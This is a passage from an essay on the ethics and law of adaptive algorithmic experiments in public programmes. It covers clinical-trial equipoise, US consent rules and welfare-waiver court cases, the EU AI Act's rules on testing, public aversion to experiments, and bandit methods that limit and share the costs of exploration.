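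Alex John London, who proposed the test of equal concern for participants, disagrees. He argues that if each treatment would still be recommended by some informed experts, a doctor could acceptably give a patient any of them, so a lottery among them is acceptable at any odds. London suggests that changing odds can represent a health system in which experts gradually change their minds.

I find London's argument convincing as a defence of moderate odds.

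The equipoise argument is weaker at extreme odds. At 99.6 percent, few experts would still recommend programme A, so an agency that relies on this argument should stop assigning people to A at about that point. The argument also shows only that unequal odds are permissible. As Sim notes, if an unequal split is compatible with equipoise, it is unclear why participants' welfare should require anyone to keep adjusting the split.

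Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, conclude that the claimed ethical advantage does not hold up in two-arm trials or early-phase research. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a 2025 defence of the method, calls it ironic that critics consider the method unethical, since Thompson proposed it to avoid "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Robertson and colleagues, who are neutral on the method, also see little scope for a two-arm adaptive trial to beat an equal split on every measure. They are more optimistic about trials with several arms, which Hey and Kimmelman's conclusion about two-arm trials does not cover.

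Recent practical advice is similar. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a 2025 guide, suggests that fixed or only slightly adaptive odds may be preferable with two arms. With several arms and a shared control group, it suggests assigning a fixed, relatively high share of participants to the control group and using adaptive odds for the other arms.

American law encourages adaptive trials in general. According to *The Real‐World Ethics of Adaptive‐Design Clinical Trials*, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 told the Food and Drug Administration to help companies use adaptive methods. Robertson and colleagues cite the agency's 2019 guidance on planning such trials with simulations, which can show how often a design would declare a useless treatment effective.

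### What carries over to public policy

Governments often have more than two options, which strengthens the case for adapting. An equal split gives the best programme to half of the participants when there are two programmes, but to only 11 percent when there are nine. *Adaptive Experimental Design*, by Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, reports simulated experiments with nine arms and 1,000 people in ten batches. The last two columns show the typical error in the estimated success rate of the best arm, in percentage points.

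| True success rates | Thompson chose the best arm | Equal split chose the best arm | Error, Thompson | Error, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm at 20%, eight at 10% | 96.8% | 90.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 71.5% | 63.5% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 19.3% | 18.0% | 3.3 | 2.4 |

When one or two arms were clearly better than the rest, Thompson sampling moved people away from the poor arms and also provided more information about the best one. When the arms were nearly equal, it assigned more people to arms that had done well by chance, which made the estimate less precise. Participants also had almost nothing to gain from better assignment in that case.

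An adaptive design can also be worse for participants than an equal split. Governments often want to compare the best programme with no programme, but ordinary Thompson sampling would leave few people in a poorly performing control group. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore designed a version that keeps adding people to the control group until it is as large as the leading arm. They used it in an online survey to test five ways to get people to answer factual questions about the economy accurately. Of 1,258 Republicans, 552 got the leading treatment, a chance to win a gift card, and 493 were in the control group. The estimated effect had a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 under an equal split.

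An equal split would have put only about 210 of them in the control group. The larger control group makes no difference to anyone's welfare in a survey, but in a job programme where the control group gets no help, the same design could more than double the number of people who go without it.

Large samples make uneven groups less of a problem. If 100,000 people pass through an employment service, an arm with 5 percent of them still has 5,000 participants. The size of the population outside the trial matters too. Robertson and colleagues contrast heart disease, where nearly everyone who benefits from a trial is outside it, with a rare childhood cancer, where many of the patients may be in it. Most public programmes are closer to the heart disease case, so reliable evidence is more valuable relative to participants' gains.

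Royall's argument is weaker for policy, where no doctor owes a duty to each participant. But governments are expected to treat citizens equally, so an official may have more trouble than a doctor explaining why two people with the same claim had different odds of getting each policy.

The benefits to participants have also been small so far, as in the Jordanian and Indian experiments. The case for moving participants toward the policy that seems best is strongest when there are several programmes, results arrive quickly and some programmes are likely to be much worse than others. With two programmes, an agency can often protect people more simply by keeping the split equal, checking the results regularly and stopping once the answer is clear. *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* describes this as an ethical advantage of frequent interim analysis, because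 the trial may need fewer people.

### Designs that serve several values

Improving average outcomes is only one way to be fair to participants. Picard (2023), in *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?*, sets out four criteria: good outcomes for participants, a simple rule announced in advance, equal chances for people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as sex, and minimal collection of personal data. A contextual bandit is the best design if only outcomes matter, while an ordinary randomised trial is best if only the simple rule matters. Picard argues for hybrid designs because people hold different values.

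Picard illustrates this with four equally large groups, defined by one characteristic that the experimenter may use and one that is protected. In the version below, the first is work experience and the second is sex. The effect column shows the programme's average benefit or harm on an arbitrary scale, and the other columns show each person's chance of getting the programme. The hybrid puts a weight of 0.7 on equal chances, 0.2 on the simple rule and 0.1 on outcomes.

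| Group | Effect | Randomised trial | Contextual bandit | Bandit that ignores sex | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced men | +1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 57% |
| Inexperienced women | −2 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Experienced men | −1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| Experienced women | +5 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average gain per person | | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

The hybrid achieves most of the bandit's gain while narrowing the gap between men and women with the same experience. But none of the four algorithms Picard simulated produces it, and calculating it requires knowing the effects the experiment is supposed to measure. The model also gives a design no credit for simplicity once anyone's odds differ from the announced figure, so the hybrid gains nothing from simplicity's weight of 0.2. In practice, a government could do better by publishing its formula and a guaranteed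 minimum chance before enrolment starts.

Equal chances can also conflict with avoiding harm. The programme makes experienced men worse off, but the hybrid gives it to 43 percent of them to bring their chances closer to women's. The bandit that ignores sex gives it to all of them. Once the results had made that harm clear, both methods would fail London's test of equal concern.

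## Do people have to consent, and what do they object to?

A doctor running a trial normally needs each patient's consent, whatever the odds of getting each treatment, but a government can often change a benefit or a job programme for some people and not others without anyone's consent. Whether a government needs consent depends less on how much people could lose than on how the law classifies its action.

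### Consent under the Common Rule

The Common Rule regulations protect people in research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". An institutional review board must normally approve a study before it starts. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and it checks that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits.

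Researchers must then get informed consent. They must explain the study's purpose, duration, risks and benefits, describe any better alternatives, and say that people who refuse will keep any benefits they are otherwise entitled to. In a trial of programmes A and B, each jobseeker would learn that a computer will pick the programme, and could say no without losing unemployment benefit.

Requiring consent is hard to combine with some policy experiments. For example, a government cannot learn much about a compulsory charge by testing it only on people who agree to pay. Federal agencies rarely face this problem, because the Common Rule exempts projects that they run, fund or approve to study or improve public benefits and services. The exemption covers changes to eligibility procedures and payment levels. The agency must list the project publicly before it begins, but does not need approval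 from a review board or consent from participants.

ETSU's *Exempt Category 5*, a university guide for researchers, notes that the word "improve" is a recent addition. The word suits adaptive algorithms, which are designed to improve a programme during the study. Under HHS guidance written for the previous version of the rule, a project must have specific authority in a federal statute and must not involve significant physical invasions or intrusions on privacy. Universities can also insist on a review that the rule does not require.

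Programmes that only a state or city funds generally fall outside this exemption, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB). If the Common Rule applies to a study of such a programme, a review board must approve it, but the board can waive consent if the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. For most other research, the risk must also be minimal and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, but these two conditions do not apply to state and local benefit programmes. A board that judged the overall risks reasonable could therefore let a city withhold rent support from a control group without the group's consent.

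### How benefit experiments escaped review

Section 1115 of the Social Security Act lets the federal health secretary waive rules for experiments in welfare programmes and in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The secretary must judge that the experiment is "likely to assist in promoting the objectives" of the programme.

In the early 1970s, New York used this power to require some welfare recipients to work for their benefits. One project covered areas with about 25 percent of the state's cases in the main family welfare programme, and a second covered about 2.5 percent. People who refused a suitable job without good cause could lose assistance. Recipients sued, partly because people elsewhere in the state faced no such requirement.

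In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, let both projects go ahead. It reasoned that an official may approve a programme on weaker evidence when the programme is openly experimental and has a fixed end date, since experience would be the best test of the recipients' fears. The court also held that equal treatment under the Constitution does not require a state to choose between doing nothing and changing the rules for everyone at once. The state needed only a rational reason for treating the areas differently, and finding out whether a policy should apply to everyone was a rational reason. The court did temporarily block a penalty that would have suspended benefits for 30 days after a recipient lost a hearing, because the threat might stop people from requesting hearings.

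Georgia's experiment three years later raised the question of consent more directly. The state charged Medicaid patients $2 for most visits to a doctor and up to $25 for the first day of a hospital stay, to find out whether small charges would discourage unnecessary care. Federal law otherwise guaranteed this care for free. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia upheld the secretary's approval of the experiment but ruled that the patients were human subjects under the research regulations of the time. The department had already accepted that its survey of patients needed review, because the questions might cause shame or embarrassment. The judge thought it illogical to review the questions but not the charges, which could lead poor families to go without care or food.

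The department warned that a consent requirement would rule out any experiment that reduced benefits. The judge replied that only people at risk would have to consent, that the regulations existed to protect those people, and that the state could offer people incentives to take part. He gave Georgia 45 days to submit the charges to a review board or stop the project.

The ruling interpreted the department's own regulations, so the department could change them. HHS's *Waiver of Requirements as Applied to Medicaid Demonstration Projects Involving Cost-Sharing* (1982) removed experiments with patient charges from review. HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983) then exempted benefit experiments in general, on the grounds that officials already reviewed these projects, understood benefits better than review boards did, and made similar decisions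 about who gets what in their everyday work.

Most of the roughly 50 public comments opposed the change. The strongest objection came from a presidential commission on research ethics, which said that review by officials could not replace review by a board unless the reviewers included people independent of the programme. The commission was especially worried about experiments that cut benefits for some people while others in the same situation kept theirs, and it wanted those to stay under review. The department refused because "many, if not most" of its projects could count as reducing benefits in some way.

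That reply shows that the exemption would cover the very experiments in which participants had the most to lose. Officials routinely set benefit levels, but they normally apply the same rule to everyone in the same position. Giving similar people different benefits as an experiment is a separate decision, and the officials who want the results are poorly placed to judge whether it is fair.

The 1983 rule kept one safeguard by requiring written consent if the secretary found that a project endangered participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being. The current exemption does not repeat this requirement, but the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on funding certain experiments involving human participants* (2021) still bars the department from paying for such a project without written consent. That bar applies only after the secretary or a court finds the danger, so it protects few people if nobody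 looks for danger.

### Work requirements, first as an experiment and then as law

Courts have since read section 1115 more strictly. In *Beno v. Shalala* (1994), another federal appeals court rejected the approval of welfare cuts in California and explained that a cut made only to save money would not qualify as an experiment.

Arkansas later got permission to require Medicaid recipients aged 19 to 49 to spend at least 80 hours a month working, studying, training or looking for a job, as the D.C. Circuit's *Gresham v. Azar* (2020) describes. More than 18,000 people lost coverage within five months. The court struck down the approval as arbitrary. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Gresham v. Azar*, the judges held that Medicaid's main purpose is to provide health coverage, that the secretary had failed to consider how many people would lose it, and that he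 could not substitute better health or financial independence for that purpose. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2022, after a new administration had withdrawn the approval, so other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

*Gresham* addresses what participants stand to lose in terms of the programme's own purpose, a question *Aguayo* largely left to officials. On this reasoning, an agency that wanted an algorithm to test stricter benefit rules would have to estimate beforehand how many people would lose benefits while the algorithm learned.

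Congress wrote Medicaid work requirements into law in 2025, which removed the need for an experiment. A group of states asked a federal judge to pause the regulation that sets out the details, but the judge refused, unconvinced that it would do them irreparable harm (Olsen, 2026, *Judge rejects states’ bid to pause Medicaid work requirements*). States must therefore comply by 1 January 2027 (Hassanein, 2026, *Judge rejects states’ bid to block Medicaid work rules*). The states had more success in October, when a judge blocked a rule on how chronically ill people must prove that they are "medically frail" and so exempt (ABC News, 2026, *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty*). The government could still appeal (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Judge strikes down CMS ‘medical frailty’ policy for Medicaid work requirements*).

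Arkansas had to show that its Medicaid work requirement was a worthwhile experiment and served the program's objectives. Congress didn't have to show either before imposing a similar requirement nationwide. American law can therefore require more justification for trying a harsh policy on some people than for imposing it on everyone.

### Testing AI systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act bases its rules on the technology rather than the study. Articles 60 and 61 govern tests of high-risk AI systems on real people before launch. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. An algorithm that stops or grants housing support would probably count as high-risk, while one that only chooses between two job-search courses might not.

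Before such a test, the developer must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. In many countries, approval is automatic if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. People must freely consent after learning what the test is for, how long it will last and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged.

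The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, when asking people would make the test impossible. Then the test must not negatively affect the people tested, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards. Benefit agencies always need consent. They may also struggle to meet the requirement that decisions be reversible, because an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly withheld but can't undo the six months a jobseeker spent in the worse programme.

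These rules protect people while a developer tests whether an AI system works, but not when a government uses a finished system to test which policy works. The consent requirement ends once an agency puts the system into service, even if the system keeps exploring. The Act provides for systems that keep learning in service. Their developers must guard against feedback loops but do not need a new assessment for changes they planned and documented at the start. Other duties apply to a high-risk system in service, including human oversight, an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and notice to people that it is involved in decisions about them.

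Many of those duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems used for public benefits, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate chapter, which the original Act scheduled for 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, an agency could therefore face stricter rules for testing a system than for running it. The EU's data-protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, but national legislation can authorise them.

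### Research, testing or ordinary administration?

An algorithm that keeps adjusting a live programme can fall into any of these categories, depending mainly on its purpose and who runs it.

| Situation | Likely category | Main protections | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university studies the algorithm with US federal money and plans to publish general findings | Research | Review board, and consent unless the board waives it | Little |
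| A US federal agency compares versions of a benefit | Exempt research | Entry on a public list; approval under section 1115 if the project suspends normal rules | Review board and consent |
| A US agency lets the algorithm improve its own service | Ordinary administration | Constitutional rights, hearings and court review | Review board, consent and usually the public list |
| An EU agency tries out a high-risk system before launch | Real-world testing | Approved plan, consent, withdrawal and a time limit | Some of the duties that apply after launch |
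| An EU agency runs the system after launch | Ordinary use | Oversight, impact assessment and notice, once in force | Consent, withdrawal and the time limit |

Most permanent adaptive systems would probably fall in the third row. If the employment service wants only to place its own jobseekers better, it is not trying to produce generalisable knowledge, so its use of the algorithm is not research under the Common Rule. If a researcher joins the team to publish the results, the same assignments may need approval. The rule's definition of research also excludes some public-health work. If the United States had run a border-testing system like Greece's, its exploration tests would probably have been excluded as disease surveillance.

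Under ordinary administration, a claimant can usually challenge a decision to stop a benefit, and a court can overturn an irrational rule. But a hearing is designed to establish whether officials applied the rule correctly, so it gives little help to a jobseeker who was eligible for two programmes and was assigned the worse one to give the algorithm more data on it.

*Aguayo* gives a reason to treat permanent exploration less leniently. The court deferred to officials because New York's projects had a fixed end date and remained under federal supervision. An algorithm that never stops exploring has no end date, and its assignment rule may change every day without anyone approving the change. None of the cases above dealt with such a system, so it is unclear how far a court would defer.

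### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

Most research on public attitudes uses short invented scenarios. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on doctors' badges, some read that he or she hung them on posters, and others read that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other and then adopted whichever saved more lives. People rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy.

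Meyer and colleagues often found the same pattern across 16 studies with 5,873 participants and nine topics, including poverty relief and self-driving cars. It was no weaker among people with more education or scientific knowledge. Some people thought a policy needs consent if it applies to half the population but not if it applies to everyone, and some thought experts should already know what works, though no single belief explained the results.

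Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argued in *The minimum mean paradox* that such averages could mislead. Suppose that people rate policies from 1 to 5, disagree about which is better, and judge an experiment by whichever arm they like less:

| | Badge | Poster | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The other half | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The experiment scores a full point below both policies, although nobody objects to experimenting itself. *Critical Condition* (2020), by the same three researchers, reports six studies of company experiments. People who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. When people found a policy unacceptable, they objected less to an experiment that included it than to the policy itself.

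In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each person to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. They counted people as averse to the experiment only if they rated it below the policy they liked least. Some people did, so the objections can't all be explained by people averaging their views of the two policies.

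In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024) applied the same strict test to 2,909 members of the public and two groups of clinicians (895 and 1,254 people). Depending on the scenario and group, 28 to 57 percent were averse to the experiment, while 6 to 35 percent rated it above both policies. Clinicians, who rely on trials in their work, were not reliably more favourable than the public.

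Evidence on governments is more encouraging. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a representative sample of Dutch voters and found strong support for policy experiments, especially among voters with no firm opinion about the policy. When researchers told politicians what voters thought, the politicians adjusted their own stated views accordingly. Officials who wrongly believe that the public dislikes experiments may therefore avoid trials that voters would have accepted. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis, 2023) also questions how common the aversion is. The results seem to depend heavily on the scenario and on how researchers ask, so no single percentage can describe public opinion.

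None of these studies asked about an algorithm that changes people's odds of getting each option as results arrive. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Tehranisa and Meurer (2014), in *Can Response-Adaptive Randomization Increase Participation in Acute Stroke Trials?*, described an imaginary stroke trial to people in a hospital emergency department. About two thirds were willing to join when the odds would shift towards the better treatment, compared with just over half when the odds were fixed. This suggests that people like the idea of better odds, but these people could choose whether to take part. Benefit claimants may feel differently if government software assigns them to a policy without asking.

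### What an objection should change

If people object to one arm of an experiment, the government should reconsider that arm. Critics of the Nairobi water trial objected to the disconnections themselves, so a better explanation of randomisation would not have answered them. If Mislavsky and colleagues are right that people judge an experiment by its worst arm, adaptive assignment will not answer such objections either. Cutting the share of people in an unacceptable arm from 50 to 5 percent helps those who avoid it, but the experiment still includes that arm.

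An objection to comparing two acceptable policies is a much weaker reason to stop. Without a trial, the employment service might put all 100,000 jobseekers on programme A and place 5,000 fewer of them in jobs than it could have. Its trial, with 1,000 people on each programme, would place 50 fewer. Someone who accepts A for everyone but objects to the trial is accepting a larger possible loss because it is less visible.

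A stronger version of the objection is that officials who apply a law to only a few people can escape the "political retribution" they would face if it affected many. *Aguayo* quotes this warning from Justice Robert Jackson. The court thought the warning did not apply when a state rationally picked areas in which to test a policy before deciding what to do everywhere. It could apply to an algorithm that learns to place burdens on people who seldom complain or appeal, particularly if complaints lower its reward.

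Secrecy makes that problem worse, so an expected objection is a reason to disclose an experiment. People can contest an arm only if they know that it exists, their odds of being assigned to it, and when the experiment will end. Disclosure is still not consent, because someone who depends on a benefit cannot opt out of dealing with the agency that pays it. Disclosure is enough when every arm is something the government could fairly have given that person anyway. If an arm takes away something the person is owed, the government should either leave that arm out or ask for real consent and guarantee the normal benefit to anyone who refuses.

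## How can exploration costs be limited and shared?

A government that experiments without asking for consent can still decide beforehand how much people may lose and who may lose it. It can cap the total loss, limit each person's loss, spread the loss among groups, or let people choose for themselves. Most of these limits slow learning, and some create other problems.

### A floor under the total

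Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. The condition they set must hold after every person:

expected successes so far ≥ (1 − α) × successes expected under the existing policy

Here α is the share that the agency is willing to lose. Suppose the existing policy gets 20 percent of people into work and the agency accepts a 5 percent loss. After 1,000 people, the existing policy would have produced 200 jobs, so the floor is 190. A new programme that might fail completely could lose 0.2 jobs per participant, so the agency can try it on at most 50 of the 1,000 people.

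The limit loosens as results come in. Once the agency is confident that the new programme succeeds at least 15 percent of the time, each person in it risks only 0.05 of a job, and the limit rises to 200 people in 1,000. Once the agency is confident of a success rate of at least 19 percent, there is no limit.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as standard UCB does. It then checks whether the total would stay above the floor if every new arm were only as good as the bottom of its confidence interval. If so, the next person gets the chosen arm. Otherwise, they get the existing policy, which widens the margin above the floor and allows more exploration later.

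With K new arms and n people, worst-case regret without a floor grows roughly as √(Kn). The floor adds roughly K/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the existing policy's success rate, so halving the permitted loss α doubles the addition. A cruder plan, which uses only the existing policy until the total loss the floor permits is large enough to cover any likely loss, instead multiplies regret by about 1/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case, even if the floor applies only at the end.

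The floor limits the total loss but not the loss to any one person. If the new programme fails, the 50 people in it lose their entire 20 percent chance of a job, while the other 950 lose nothing. Any allowed loss that goes unused also accumulates. After 10,000 people on the existing policy, the agency could send the next 526 to a programme that helps none of them. It could prevent this by applying the floor to each month and each group separately, although it would then learn more slowly.

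The condition also applies to expected jobs, not actual ones. Even if everyone got the existing policy, the number of jobs would fall below 190 by chance about one time in five. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the rewards people actually receive, but it assumes that the existing policy gives a known, constant reward, which fits a fixed cash benefit better than a job programme.

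Any such floor is only as fair as the existing policy. If the government already gives people less than it owes them, 95 percent of the current amount is not an acceptable minimum. MacKay made the same objection to judging the Nairobi water trial by the company's usual practice.

### Restricting the arms to safe ones

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition, under which every action must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the existing policy's. With the numbers above, the agency could not give anyone a programme with a success rate below 19 percent.

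The agency must then know that an arm is safe before trying it. This is feasible if the arms are similar. An agency that pays jobseekers a $100 travel grant could try $95, use the results to predict the effect of $90, and continue in small steps. It can't do this with a new kind of programme, because it has no similar results. Unless evidence from elsewhere shows that the programme is safe, the agency will never try it, however good it might be.

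### Budgets and stopping rules

An exploration budget caps the number of people whom the agency may assign to an arm to learn how well it works, or the number of successes it may give up. A cap on people is easier to enforce, because the loss per person is usually what the agency is trying to find out. Minimum shares, such as the 5 percent in the Jordanian trial, also need an end date, because otherwise the losses keep growing. A cap matters especially for burdens such as random tax audits. Henderson and colleagues note that critics oppose these audits because they fall on compliant taxpayers.

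A stopping rule ends exploration once it is clear which option is better. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) analyses a rule that assigns people to two arms at random until the arms' confidence intervals no longer overlap, then gives everyone the better arm. In the employment example, with success rates of 20 and 25 percent, these intervals would separate only after about 37,000 people had been through each programme. By then, about 1,840 fewer people would have found jobs than if everyone had been given the better programme.

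The rule takes so long because Slivkins makes the intervals wide enough to be almost never wrong. An agency that stopped when the gap reached three standard errors would need about 1,250 people per programme if the observed rates matched the true ones, and would lose about 63 jobs. It would also be more likely to stop because of a fluke, especially if it checked often. If the programmes are nearly equal, both versions of the rule might run forever, so the agency also needs a cap, although continuing then does little harm to each person.

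### Letting preferences and predictions set the odds

An ordinary trial gives the same odds to someone who badly wants a treatment and someone who would rather avoid it. Narita (2021), in *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, proposes a design that takes account of both people's preferences and the treatment's predicted effect on them. He calls it Experiment-as-Market, because a computer runs an imaginary market in chances of treatment:

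1. The researchers predict each treatment's effect on each person from earlier data, and ask or estimate how much the person would pay for it.
2. The computer gives everyone the same budget of artificial money.
3. It sets a price for each treatment, which is lower for people whom the treatment should help more.
4. It works out what each person would buy, and adjusts the prices until demand matches the number of places.
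5. It mixes the resulting odds with those of an ordinary trial, so that nobody's chance of any treatment is too close to 0 or 1.

Suppose 100 jobseekers want 50 places on a course, and each has 60 tokens. A guaranteed place costs 80 tokens for the half whom the course is expected to help most and 240 for the others. Each person in the first group can buy a 75 percent chance of a place, and each person in the second a 25 percent chance, which fills exactly 50 places. Being richer does not help, because someone who would pay twice as much for every treatment can still buy only the same chances with their tokens.

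Narita proves that no other design with the same number of places and the same limits on the odds of treatment could make some people better off, in both preferences and predicted effects, without making others worse off. Researchers can still measure the treatment's effect without bias by comparing people who had the same odds, since chance alone decided which of them got the treatment, and averaging across these comparisons.

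Narita tested the design on data from an experiment in Kenya that protected springs from contamination and reduced child diarrhoea by 4.5 percentage points. He simulated a new trial with the same 1,540 households, keeping every household's chance of treatment between 20 and 80 percent. On average, households valued what they were assigned about 89 percent more than in an ordinary trial, and predicted child diarrhoea was 0.8 percentage points lower. The median p-value was about 0.04, compared with 0.03 in an ordinary trial, so the trial lost little precision.

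Narita's trial has only been simulated, not run in the field. Berk Özler, a World Bank economist, writes in Development Impact's *Incorporating participant welfare and ethics into RCTs* that its benefits depend on accurate predictions for individuals, which are noisy. He also asks whether it matters that the original researchers randomised springs, while Narita's simulation assigned households. Neighbours who share a spring can't have different odds of clean water from it. Ideally, the predictions come from an earlier trial, whose participants didn't have the design's safeguards.

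People might also misstate their preferences to improve their odds of getting the treatment they want. Narita proves that this gains them almost nothing in a large enough trial, and in his simulations even the most effective lies gained about 2 percent. That result depends on the trial's design. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) shows that people who know the assignment rule may answer strategically, and derives a rule that gives them no strong reason to. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) extends Narita's method to trials with several stages of treatment. It also describes a simpler alternative, in which people with strong preferences get the treatment they want and researchers randomise only the rest, so the randomised comparison covers only people without strong preferences.

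Narita's prices favour the people who would benefit most, who may not have the strongest claim. If the course helps recent graduates more than people who have been out of work for years, the graduates get better odds. A government that owes more to the long-term unemployed would have to give them a larger budget, which Narita's framework allows.

### When minorities explore too much or too little

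Exploration affects a larger share of a small group if the agency has to learn about that group separately. Suppose 95,000 jobseekers belong to a majority and 5,000 to a minority, and B is better for both by five points. By Lai and Robbins's limit, a good algorithm that treats the groups separately must send about 1,640 majority members (1.7 percent) and about 1,220 minority members (24 percent) to A. If it pooled the results, it would have to send about 1.6 percent of each group to A.

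Pooling harms the minority if its members need something different. If A were better for them by five points, an algorithm that ignored group membership would still settle on B because of the majority's results. The minority would lose about 250 jobs through too little exploration, and the service would have too few recent results from minority members in A to notice.

Sharing data can hurt a minority even when one policy is best for everyone. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example in which drivers must cross one of two bridges. The 95 percent of drivers in the majority can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but one in twenty can use either.

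An algorithm that favours uncertain options soon collects a lot of data on the top bridge from the majority, so it sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps them if it is slower. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because the bridges are too similar for the data to show which is faster.

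In their example, the minority's total loss grows with the square root of the number of drivers, but it is tiny. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so together they lose at most 2.5 points. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that the harm nearly disappears if people's characteristics vary enough and the algorithm always picks the option that looks best. Baek and Farias (2021) add in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that for any fixed difference between the bridges, the harm becomes negligible in the long run, though that may not help if the government ends the programme after two years.

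Baek and Farias identify a more lasting problem, which is that total losses can be smallest when only the worse-off group tries an untested programme. Suppose a new programme open to two groups has a true success rate of 10 percent. The first group's usual programme succeeds 20 percent of the time and the second group's 50 percent. Trying the new programme therefore lowers a person's chance of success by 10 percentage points in the first group and 40 in the second.

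A standard upper confidence bound rule produces this outcome without anyone intending it. Whenever the new programme's score rises above 20 percent, someone in the first group gets the programme and the score falls again, so the score almost never reaches the 50 percent at which anyone in the second group would get it. Baek and Farias prove that under any rule that minimises total long-run regret, the group whose best option is weakest gains nothing from sharing data with other groups.

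Baek and Farias propose dividing exploration using John Nash's method for bargaining. Each group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone, and the algorithm maximises the sum of the logarithms of these gains. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the algorithm gives every group some gain if possible. They applied the method to data on 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold. The table shows the long-run regret they calculated, on a relative scale, for three racial groups labelled A, B and C.

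| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Group C's gain rises from 7.6 to 24.6, and the total gain falls by only 0.8 percent. But group C still bears about two thirds of the regret, so the division is fair in Nash's sense but far from equal. The algorithm must also use patients' race to decide who explores. A government that is not allowed to treat people differently by race might have to use districts or age groups instead.

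Exploration can also fall repeatedly on whoever comes first. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies people who keep returning to a system, such as drivers using a navigation app. In its example, each of two options has a random value between 0 and 1 each day. The first person tries one and gets 0.5 on average. The second gets the same option if it was worth at least 0.5 and the other if not, for an average of 0.625.

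If the same person always goes second, they will be about 10 points ahead after 80 days. With a random order each day, the gap will typically be about two points. If the system can influence who goes first, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the expected gap stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. A government could similarly rotate new policies among schools or districts, but rotation does little for jobseekers who use a service only once.

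### Recommending instead of assigning

Governments often can't assign people to options, because people choose their own course, doctor or route. They have little reason to try an option that looks worse just to inform others. Incentivised exploration, the subject of Slivkins's chapter, gets some of them to try such an option by controlling what they are told.

Suppose jobseekers think that programme A's success rate is equally likely to be 10 or 40 percent, so they expect 25 percent. They expect 20 percent from programme B, which is untested. The first jobseekers choose A, and the service learns A's true rate. If the service publishes that rate, the next person will try B only if the rate is 10 percent, so B has a 50 percent chance of remaining untested.

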